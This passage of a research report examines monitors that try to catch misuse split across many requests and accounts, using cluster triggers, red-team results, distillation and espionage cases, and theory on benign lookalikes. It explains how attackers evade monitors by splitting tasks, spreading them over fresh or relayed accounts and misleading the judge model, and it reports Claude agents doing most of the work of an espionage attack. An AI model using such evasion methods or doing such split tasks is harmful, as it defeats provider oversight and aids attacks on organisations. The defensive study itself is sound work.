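| 6. Shorten the log files on several computers | F | 0.25 | 0.75 | Joins cluster 1 and goes to the judge |

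When request 5 arrives, cluster 1 contains only two earlier requests with scores above 0.3, so the system allows it. When request 6 arrives, the cluster contains three such requests, and their scores total 1.20. The judge reads request 6 alongside requests 1, 3 and 5.

Suppose one intruder controls accounts A, C, E and F. If the excerpts all mention the same hospital's computers, the judge may identify a break-in and refuse request 6, but the intruder will already have three answers. The same four requests could also come from a hospital IT department moving to new servers, with each employee using a separate account.

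Account D belongs to a student whose script doesn't work. The student's low score keeps request 4 out of the evidence against the others. But if the student had sent that request sixth, the system would have sent it to the judge alongside three strangers' suspicious requests, and the judge might have refused it.

The outcome also depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.76, requests 5 and 6 would probably have fallen outside cluster 1, and the judge would not have read any of the requests. At 0.10, the soup recipe would have joined the network requests. Its near-zero score would have done little harm, but its embedding would have pulled the cluster's centre away from the subject of the campaign.

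### Why most requests see little delay

Brown and colleagues express the cost of handling one request as

$$T_t=O(1)+O(dM_t+M_t\log M_t)+q_tC_{\text{cc}}$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ describes how a cost grows and leaves out constant factors.

- $O(1)$ is the cost of the standard monitor, which doesn't grow with the number of earlier requests.
- $dM_t$ is the cost of comparing an embedding of $d$ numbers with $M_t$ cluster centres.
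- $M_t\log M_t$ is the cost of sorting the results.
- $C_{\text{cc}}$ is the cost of the judge that reads across contexts.
- $q_t$ is 1 if the request goes to that judge and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers and the record contains a million requests in 10,000 clusters. Comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes about 10 million multiplications, while comparing it with every stored request would take a billion. Clustering the whole record again would take about $10^{15}$ if the work grows with the square of the number of requests, as Brown and colleagues assume. A modern processor can compare a request with the centres in a fraction of a second, so the search adds little to the time the standard monitor already needs.

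The savings depend on having far fewer clusters than requests. A higher similarity threshold produces more clusters, which slow every search and take more storage. In the tests, the stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters, as the team predicted.

The long delays come from the judge, which few requests need. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone. More than 1% of users may still notice a delay, because an AI agent may send hundreds of requests during one job. If 1% of requests go to the judge at random, an agent that sends 200 has an 87% chance of at least one long wait. In practice, the waits would probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as security engineers, and most others would see none.

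### Fifty campaigns hidden in innocent traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 tasks from cybersecurity benchmarks. A weaker model supervised each task and gave pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents in fresh conversations. The monitor could read only the agents' side. The team then mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many innocent ones, taken from public records of coding agents and web use. They repeated the test five times with new samples of innocent traffic.

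The comparison was with a standard monitor that used the same model and the same safety instructions but no record of other conversations.

| Innocent traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
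| 100 times | Stateful, less strict about false alarms | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show the largest practical difference. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor disrupted more than twice as many innocent conversations.

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. When it was set to catch 85% of campaigns, 99% of all campaigns took at most about 25 harmful steps before a refusal or the end of the attack. With a standard monitor that caught 68%, the limit was 37 steps. Part of this improvement comes from the higher catch rate, because the team counted all the harmful steps in a missed campaign. Twenty-five steps would still give an attacker a lot of help, although most campaigns would have ended sooner.

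Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the results at 10 and 100 times come from settings with different refusal rates. But one would expect the advantage to narrow if more innocent requests enter each cluster and dilute the evidence.

At 100 times, the gap between 65.8% and 55% is about five of the 50 tasks. Repeating the test with new innocent traffic reduces the effect of chance variation in that traffic, but it doesn't add new attacks. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that a shared record helps, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

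Real campaigns may also be harder to group than the test tasks. Many of those tasks are security puzzles whose solution is a hidden piece of text, so even disguised pieces of a task can share an instruction to find a particular string. The prompts of a spy copying a company's files would have no such instruction in common. The team used the puzzles as a stand-in for attacks and didn't argue that providers should refuse them. Its policy still allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work.

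### What the refusal rates would mean in a large service

Tamkin and colleagues mention "millions of messages" a day on Anthropic's services in 2024, but they don't give the number of conversations. If a service had a million innocent conversations a day, a refusal rate of 1.47% would disrupt 14,700 of them, a rate of 4.30% would disrupt 43,000, and the standard monitor's rate of 9.01% would disrupt 90,100.

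Checking 14,700 items a day at five minutes each would take 1,225 hours, or about 150 people working eight-hour shifts. Systems that send alerts to customers have to work with much less reviewer time. Help Net Security notes that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a regulated firm has to staff the review queue itself.

Harmful conversations would be far rarer in practice than in the experiment. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002%, or roughly five, contained requests that broke its election rules. If conversations that belong to cyber campaigns were equally rare, a million conversations would include about 20 of them. At the 1.47% rate, even a monitor that caught all 20 would disrupt 735 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

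These totals may be too high for a general chatbot. The innocent traffic in the experiment came largely from software work, which looks more like a cyberattack than a conversation about recipes does. According to the judge's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. A provider could also run the trigger only on requests that involve code or networks.

For software developers, though, the published rates may be about right. At a rate of 1.47%, a developer who has 40 conversations a month would have a 45% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if refusals were independent. Many companies would find that hard to accept in a tool their staff use daily. The same rate looks more tolerable if a suspicious cluster leads to a quiet second check instead of a refusal.

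### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues also asked six red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to try to defeat the monitor. The red-teamers could inspect the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could clear the monitor's record to start again. Over two months, they produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses in the design. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the monitor now collects evidence from a set of related clusters instead of only the closest one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. In response, the team removed duplicates, ranked the stored requests by suspicion, and showed the judge only the highest-ranked ones.

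The monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, which the team hadn't designed it to do. People who try to get past a model's refusals tend to reuse versions of the same attempt, even after switching accounts. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged more of these requests. Longer activity within one conversation raised the share of flagged requests only up to about 8,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the record of other sessions contributed something that a longer conversation history did not.

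The monitor also caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the judge, and all 29 sessions with a task split inside one conversation. These rates may overstate how well it would catch one patient attacker, who would leave far less related evidence than six people making thousands of attempts at a limited set of tasks. The red-teamers also tested successive versions of the monitor, so the results may not apply to the final one.

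The red-teamers had full access to the scores, which most real attackers would lack, so the test was stricter in that respect. Even so, Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse. A determined attacker can hide some of the evidence and complete part of a task before the monitor refuses anything.

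## Coordinated use across many accounts in practice

Accounts are coordinated when the people using them follow a common plan. Companies often also use "coordinated" for distribution, in which one person spreads requests over many accounts. Either can be used to run a campaign, so there is reason to design safeguards that detect both. Safeguards should not act on coincidences, in which many people send similar prompts without a common plan, perhaps because a question is in the news.

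One account can also serve many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A monitor that evaluated the account's history would have mixed this customer's prompts with the other customers' prompts.

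Published cases of misuse give some idea of how providers connect accounts. Providers can link accounts through the content of their prompts, which embeddings may capture, or through metadata such as the payment method, network address and time of a request.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

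Anthropic gives the data-analyst prompt as its example of such traffic and lists three signs of distillation: huge volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and subjects especially useful for training a model. All three describe groups of prompts, and a monitor could look for them in the text. Volume per account would have been a weaker clue, because accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each.

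Metadata seems to have mattered more for working out who was responsible. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the operation harder to recognise as one campaign, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

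Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" to detect distillation, including prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning, and tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It doesn't explain how these tools work, so this case is not evidence that it found the campaigns using embeddings. The company also tightened identity checks for the types of accounts fraudsters used most, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

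The accounts often belonged to proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping its traffic by payment method could reveal the network but would group the unrelated customers with the campaign. Grouping by content would separate many of those customers' requests from the campaign's but might not reveal that one service controlled all the accounts.

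### A campaign made of other people's prompts

By September, Anthropic had found further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Every request contained the same added instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Searching for that exact text might work better for finding these requests than comparing embeddings, which could mostly reflect the much longer task around it.

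Moonshot's later operation had no such common text, at least in what its customers wrote. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, returned the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the requests were spread evenly over the whole network, each account sent fewer than six a day.

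The content of these requests would have looked uncoordinated, because they came from many people asking about their own work. Those people thought they were using Kimi and had no part in Moonshot's plan. A cluster trigger based on embeddings would therefore have detected little. The evidence of a campaign was in how the requests reached Claude and what Moonshot did with the answers.

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. This is in effect a group trigger, though it may depend more on metadata than on similarity between prompts. Bans did not always end a campaign. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts,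 some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Google reported a smaller campaign against its Gemini models in February 2026, with over 100,000 prompts. The breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts sent in a single session. If that is right, Google could have detected the campaign without linking any accounts.

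### What US agencies recommend

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend three immediate actions:

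1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Companies should also look for usage that is out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise.
2. Subtly change the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that they are less useful for training.
3. Share intelligence, so that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers can connect activity that each sees only in part.

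A provider can use the usage signals in the first recommendation without reading or storing any prompts, so they are easy to add to a cluster trigger. They would probably flag Alibaba's accounts at their peak more readily than the accounts in Moonshot's network. They might also flag a growing start-up. Under the second recommendation, such a customer could receive worse answers without knowing it, whereas it would notice a refusal.

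The third recommendation addresses a problem that no single provider can solve. The agencies say the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and routes. The problem also extends beyond distillation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages.

### The 2025 espionage operation

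Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic says was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and it broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

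The operation was a split task on real networks. The attackers' software divided each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The software kept track of the whole attack and collected results from multiple sessions. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

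Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say whether this involved joining evidence across sessions. A record of a single account could have shown a sustained attack if the attackers used that account for long enough. Investigators connected the accounts afterwards. Over ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations.

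Some of the evidence in the investigation came from traffic patterns. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, too fast for a person. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. An ordinary company processing documents with Claude could produce both patterns, so without the content of the prompts they would be weak grounds for a refusal. Anthropic said after the case that it was developing new techniques for investigating large distributed cyber operations.

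A malware campaign that used ChatGPT shows more clearly why some monitoring requires comparing accounts. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, Russian-speaking attackers used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions in which they made small improvements to their code. Any one account's record would have contained very little of the project, so a monitor would have had to connect sessions from different accounts to see the malware being developed.

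### Fake news, fake grassroots and fake dates

Anthropic's September report describes an influence operation in Bangladesh in which one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The output included at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Each account produced three or four batches on average, so a trigger that detects repeated prompt templates would have had far more evidence if it compared accounts than if it judged each one separately.

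The second operation targeted Iranians and involved several people, at least four of whom worked for the media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Anthropic linked the operation to that movement. The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but they used the same AI agent platform, with long-term memory files that included approved sources and banned words. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, so the content connected accounts that ordinary account data did not. Anthropic couldn't verify how much central control there was.

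But a shared template doesn't prove a shared political aim. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets that were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The person also used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. A trigger that matched only the template would have grouped the political campaign with the advertising, and a judge would have had to check the subjects to tell them apart.

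Grouping can fail to reveal the harm even when it finds every prompt. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange. Even all the exchanges together might have looked like a popular companion app to anyone who didn't know what the studio told its users.

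OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The group sometimes generated batches of short comments, which a wider set of accounts then posted on X and Telegram. OpenAI could see the batches, but the coordination appeared after the text left its service, in accounts that the social media companies could see.

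| Case | One request by itself | What linked the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, as reported in February | An ordinary request for analysis or code | Repetition in content, plus payment, timing and network data |
| Moonshot's relay | A Kimi customer's own question | The route by which it reached Claude |
| Espionage | A routine security job | Sustained activity, then an investigation |
| Bangladesh | A request for a batch of fake news | One fixed format across 29 accounts |
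| Iranian opposition | Varied political work | The same instructions in every workspace |
| Dating apps | A companion app's conversation | Shared operator and proxy accounts |

The provider banned accounts in every case in the table, but some of the people using them may not have chosen to take part. OpenAI banned a coordinated scam network in Cambodia and found content suggesting that some of its users were human trafficking victims forced to work there. A common plan can therefore link accounts even when some of their users are acting under threat.

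### What providers leave out

These cases show that campaigns across accounts exist and that investigators can link the accounts. They provide little evidence about how well a cluster trigger would work, because providers rarely reveal which signal came first. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, two began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. In a third, Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when fake news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. All the articles came from a single Claude account, so comparing accounts would not have helped.

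Outside evidence also matters in malware cases. OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the accounts' users post evidence of their activities on Telegram. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and says it found them through "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations". Some safeguards may have judged single prompts, and some investigations may have started with a tip.

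Recall can't be calculated from such reports because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. Anthropic also says it selected notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical even of the misuse it found. Ars Technica similarly criticized Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

The reports don't give false positive rates for accounts either. Anthropic's biology section comes closest. It describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search selected activity by affiliation, not similarity, so its results can't be applied to embeddings. They do show that a group that deserves a closer look can consist mostly of legitimate work.

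### Finding the distortion before the accounts

Guo and colleagues developed their method for online product ratings, where a group of fake reviewers can shift a product's score even though each review looks plausible. They first establish that a total is abnormal, then look for accounts that keep appearing when it is. Investigators can also work in the opposite order, starting with suspicious accounts and checking what they did together.

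In the first stage, the system receives a histogram of a batch of ratings, meaning the share that gave one star, two stars and so on, along with the product's usual histogram. It doesn't know who gave the ratings. The evidence that batch $t$ is abnormal is

$$d_t=W_1(H_t,H_{\text{ref}})-b(n_t)$$

- $H_t$ is the histogram of the batch and $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the usual one.
- $W_1$, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one histogram into the other.
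- $b(n_t)$ is the average distance that chance alone would produce in a batch of $n_t$ honest ratings.

Suppose a product usually gets half four-star and half five-star ratings, and a batch of ten contains nine fives and one four. Four of the ten ratings would have to move by one star to match the usual split, so the distance is 0.4. Chance alone would produce an average distance of 0.123, and subtracting that leaves evidence of 0.277. A batch with five of each has a distance of zero and evidence of −0.123.

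The second stage begins only after the evidence for each batch is fixed. The system then looks up who took part and gives each account $u$ a score:

$$S_u=\sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t$$

Here $a_{u,t}$ is the number of ratings that the account gave in batch $t$. An account with one rating in each of three batches like the first scores 0.83. An account that also gave three ratings, but one in a batch like the first and two in batches like the second, scores 0.03. The first stage doesn't use account identities, so the system can't flag a batch as abnormal because certain accounts were in it and then flag those accounts as suspicious because the batch was abnormal.

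Guo and colleagues also work out when the method can separate the two kinds of account. Suppose both are equally active overall, fake accounts take part only while the campaign is running, and no account's own ratings noticeably change the evidence. The average difference in score per batch is then

$$q(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $q$ is the share of batches in which an account takes part, $p$ is the share in which the campaign is active, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average evidence with and without the campaign. If the campaign never stops, $p$ is 1 and the difference disappears, because honest accounts are in distorted batches just as often. In simulations, the AUC for ranking accounts was 1.000 when the campaign was active 20% of the time, 0.742 at 90% and 0.507 at 100%. The total was still visibly abnormal at 100%, but it no longer pointed to anyone.

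They then planted fake ratings in real Amazon review histories, replacing six lower ratings with five stars in each affected batch of 30. To check that the method wasn't just detecting busy accounts, they gave each fake account a twin with the same history of participation in unaltered batches. With eight ratings per account, the method's AUC was 0.744, while counting ratings gave exactly 0.5. The AUC rose to 0.909 in a test that made ratings more extreme without changing their average. Only 56% of the altered batches in that test produced positive evidence, but after eight batches the fake account scored higher than its twin in 91% of pairs.

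The method did less well on the full population of about 1.68 million real accounts. To find half the planted accounts, an investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts ranked by score, but only 907 ranked by number of ratings. The comparison favoured counting because the planted accounts had eight ratings each, which was unusually high in the data. The typical planted account scored higher than about 93% of the real accounts with eight ratings.

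A campaign can also make a total look more normal. When Guo and colleagues replaced only three ratings per batch, on a somewhat different set of products, the extra five-star ratings moved many batches closer to their usual histograms. The AUC fell to 0.182, so fake accounts usually ranked below their honest twins. Guo and colleagues recommend using the score to choose what to investigate, not for automatic enforcement. The score also worked better when combined with a measure of how often the same accounts appeared together. In a mixture of two kinds of coordination, that measure alone had an AUC of 0.750, and the combination reached 0.874.

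Guo and colleagues did not test the method on prompts, but a provider could adapt it. The histogram might record the share of each hour's traffic in each embedding cluster, and the reference might be the usual shares for that hour. Unlike star ratings, clusters have no natural order, so the provider would need another distance, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Guo and colleagues also tried. If data-analyst prompts suddenly took up ten times their normal share, the provider would use the second stage to look for accounts that kept appearing in such hours.

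This could help separate a viral prompt from a campaign. Both would distort the total, but most people who copy a viral prompt send it once or twice, while a campaign that reuses its accounts builds up high scores. A legitimate company running a large scheduled job could also build up a high score, so someone would still have to read the prompts. The method also depends on accounts lasting long enough to recur. The February distillation accounts averaged hundreds of exchanges each, which might have been enough. The malware developers' one-off sessions would have left almost nothing to add up.

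## What similarity cannot show about who is behind a group

In most of these cases, investigators connected the accounts through payments, timing, shared instructions or other links. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker whose accounts the provider can't link. They argue that a monitor may still detect requests whose answers would be harmful in combination, but it can't determine whether anyone is combining them. This is the main theoretical objection to cluster triggers.

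### Linked requests and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is a person or team that can pool all the answers it receives. The requests a coalition sends often differ from those in a linkable group.

| Situation | Groups the provider can link | Who ends up with the answers |
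|---|---|---|
| One person asks three questions from one account | One | One person |
| One person asks them from three unconnected accounts | Three | One person |
| Three strangers ask one question each | Three | Three people |
| A dozen customers send questions through a reseller's account | One | A dozen people |

A split task succeeds when one coalition holds all the answers, so the harm depends on the last column. The provider can observe only the middle column. Grouping the requests by embedding shows the provider what people are asking for, but not whether one coalition holds all the answers.

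### Two worlds with identical traffic

Suppose three new accounts send one request each. The first request is for a script that lists the computers on a network, the second is for a tool that tests passwords, and the third is for a program that summarises the results. An intruder might control all three accounts and combine the code, or the accounts might belong to a student, an administrator and an auditor who never meet.

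The texts, accounts, times and order are the same in both worlds, so a monitor receives the same input and makes the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, the intruder gets a working tool in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it refuses one, it stops an attack in the first world and turns away an innocent person in the second. Making the decisions at random doesn't help, because the probabilities are also the same in both worlds.

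Further analysis of the requests doesn't show who is behind them either. Sun and colleagues prove that this limit applies to anything a provider computes from the traffic, including embeddings, classifier scores, summaries and the answers the model would give. It applies even to a defender with the complete history, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request provides.

The proof correctly rules out certainty, but a monitor can be useful without it. If 99 of every 100 such trios came from intruders, refusing them would be sensible. In practice, a provider needs to know how many innocent people it would refuse for each attack it stops.

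### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues answer this question exactly for an attacker who tries each step once. They assume the following:

- The attacker needs every step of the task and has no other way to complete it.
- Given everything the defender can observe, each request for a step is equally likely to be the attacker's. The others are benign lookalikes.
- Each request counts towards only one step of one task.
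- The defender knows which step of each task has the fewest lookalikes.

The lowest attack success rate that any defender can then guarantee across all the tasks is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the average number of lookalikes the defender is willing to refuse, and $D$ is the sum of each task's smallest number of lookalikes for any step.

If a task's three steps have 10, 25 and 40 innocent lookalikes, $D$ is 10 because the defender does best to guard the first step. Refusing all 11 requests at that step, one of which is the attacker's, stops the attack for certain but also refuses 10 innocent requests. A defender with a budget of 2 innocent refusals can do this a fifth of the time, so the attack succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender spent the same budget on the step with 25 lookalikes, the attack would succeed 92% of the time.

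The formula implies that a provider should concentrate on the step that the fewest innocent people need. If no innocent person needed one of the steps, the provider could refuse every request for it without turning away anyone innocent, and a single-prompt monitor would be enough.

Protecting more tasks requires a larger budget. Adding a second task whose rarest step has 30 lookalikes raises $D$ to 40. The same budget of 2 then leaves each attack with a 95% chance of success.

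In Sun and colleagues' dataset, the 91 tasks have a combined $D$ of 1,998 lookalikes, or about 22 per task. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.54% of the 11,393 lookalikes. If the provider refuses at most 1% of them, about 114, and protects all the tasks equally, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. The provider could stop more attacks by leaving the tasks that require the most refusals unprotected. Refusing 2.23% of the lookalikes would then be enough to stop a quarter of the attacks.

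Assuming that each step belongs to only one task makes the defender's job look somewhat harder than it is. Several harmful tasks may need the same step, so one refusal could disrupt all of them. When Sun and colleagues recalculated with 80% of the operations shared between tasks, the proportion of lookalikes refused fell from 17.54% to 13.41%, which is a real reduction but doesn't change the conclusion.

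### Why it matters where innocent requests come from

The argument depends most on the second assumption, that the attacker's request looks no different from the innocent ones. That assumption fails if innocent requests arrive through groups that the provider recognises.

Suppose a security firm's account regularly asks for password-testing tools. A provider could refuse the first such request from each unfamiliar group and allow that group's later ones. The firm would lose only its first request, while an attacker who used a new account for that step would fail. In the dataset, when all the lookalikes for an operation come from one stable group, this rule stops every attack and refuses about 0.80% of lookalikes, which matches one refused innocent request for each of the 91 tasks.

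When every innocent request also arrives through a new group, the same rule refuses all of them, and the loss returns to 17.54%. The requests have the same text in both cases, so the more than twentyfold difference comes entirely from information about who sent them.

Real services presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random groupings and let the rule refuse 1% of lookalikes in each. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine groupings out of ten had rates between 36% and 91%. A provider that sells mainly to established companies might see a rate near the lower end, while a free chatbot with many new users would probably see a higher one. Sun and colleagues also prove that, at any fixed low rate of wrongful refusals, attackers' chance of success approaches 100% as they make more attempts.

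### Testing monitors on benign lookalikes

Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and used nine to develop their procedure. Of the other 491, 262 passed every test, including a check that a model could complete the task in pieces but not directly. They kept the 91 tasks for which every operation had at least ten lookalikes. Language models wrote the lookalikes, and each counted only if its answer passed the same automatic test as the answer to the attacker's request.

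In the replays, the attacker sometimes received the answer to the original request and sometimes the answer to one of its lookalikes, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the original's wording. A monitor could refuse at most 1% of lookalikes and 0.5% of ordinary requests, which came mainly from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sun and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds on some tasks and tested it on 21 others.

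| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Embedding clusters with a judge | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests, with a judge | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The embedding-cluster monitor, adapted from the one Brown and colleagues built, recognised the subject well, distinguishing requests for the operations from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.969. But no useful threshold kept it within the caps, so the tuning procedure chose one that refused nothing. The best practical method that met both caps, the running-summary monitor, stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. Three others let 94% to 95% of attacks succeed and still exceeded the 1% cap.

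The monitors that stayed within the caps refused attackers' requests and lookalike requests about equally often, within sampling error. They stopped the occasional attack by refusing a few requests of both kinds, without distinguishing between them.

The fourth row of the table is better evidence for the theory than the practical monitors are, because this monitor had exact information about which operation each request provided and so could not misclassify requests. It kept one record for all accounts. It stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the lookalikes, because strangers' requests together often completed a task that none of them was pursuing. In a further test on unfamiliar tasks, Sun and colleagues gave it a separate record for each group that the provider could link. It then refused no lookalikes and stopped no attacks, because each of the attacker's requests came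 from a new group.

The last row makes this imaginary monitor look better than it would be in practice, because in the experiment no innocent person ever collects all the pieces of a harmful task. Some innocent people do, such as students on a security course who each have to build the whole set of tools. A provider that knew where every answer went would still have to judge what the person wanted it for.

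### Why other tests gave better results

These results seem to contradict two more favourable ones. TwinGate caught more than three quarters of harmful tasks, and the online monitor of Brown and colleagues caught more campaigns than a standard monitor at the same false positive rate. Three differences explain most of the discrepancy.

| | TwinGate | Brown and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
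| Innocent traffic | General instructions and questions | Records of coding agents and web use | Requests for the attackers' own operations, plus ordinary traffic |
| What set an attack apart | A shared harmful aim, visible in the text | Traces that the pieces shared | Nothing that a lookalike lacked |
| What the false alarm rate counts | Requests | Conversations | Lookalikes and ordinary requests, separately |

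The choice of innocent traffic matters most when testing a trigger. A trigger can do well against a background of recipes and ordinary programming just by detecting an unusual subject. Liao and colleagues provide independent support, finding that a few similar requests with different aims hurt their search for related requests far more than a large amount of unrelated traffic did.

The choice of innocent traffic also affects the false positive rate. If one innocent request in a thousand is a lookalike, a monitor could refuse every lookalike and still have a false positive rate of only 0.1%, within TwinGate's limit of 0.2%. In Sun and colleagues' data, the monitor with perfect knowledge of each request refused about 25% of lookalikes on a set of unfamiliar tasks. In traffic where lookalikes made up 0.061% of innocent requests, that was 0.0155% of all innocent requests.

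Both figures are correct. A provider might accept fewer than two refusals in 10,000 requests across its whole customer base, but a security engineer who is refused a quarter of the time would object. An evaluation should report the rates for both all traffic and lookalikes, so that a provider can see how much disruption to expect and who bears it.

The tests also differed in whether the text showed which requests were connected. TwinGate uses no account data, and the online monitor can group requests from different accounts, so both rely on the text to find connections. In their test data, the text was often sufficient. Sun and colleagues removed that advantage by giving innocent requests the same content as the attackers' and letting the two exchange roles.

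The third difference is that Sun and colleagues tested adapted versions of both systems, which were probably weaker than the originals. Their cluster monitor used a judge with about two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, where Brown and colleagues had used GPT-4.1 mini. The judge received only the first 400 characters of a request, while the typical lookalike was more than 6,000 characters long. In nearly every lookalike, those 400 characters were background text that came before the actual request. When Sun and colleagues deleted this text, the judge gave almost all the attack requests and lookalikes the same score. The theory predicts this result for requests that provide the same things, but a judge too weak to tell any of them apart would also produce it.

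They used TwinGate's released encoders without retraining them for the new tasks. After they repaired the problems with its input, almost every request had a nearest neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.999, whether it came from an attack or not, so no threshold could separate attack requests from the rest. Some settings kept refusals of lookalikes under 1%, but they refused 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

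The failure of these two adaptations is therefore weak evidence against the original designs. The case against relying on similarity rests on the theory and on the monitor with perfect knowledge, and neither depends on how well anyone adapted a system. That case applies to services where many innocent customers do the same kind of work as attackers. The favourable results are a better guide for services where few customers do.

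### Whether real attackers leave links

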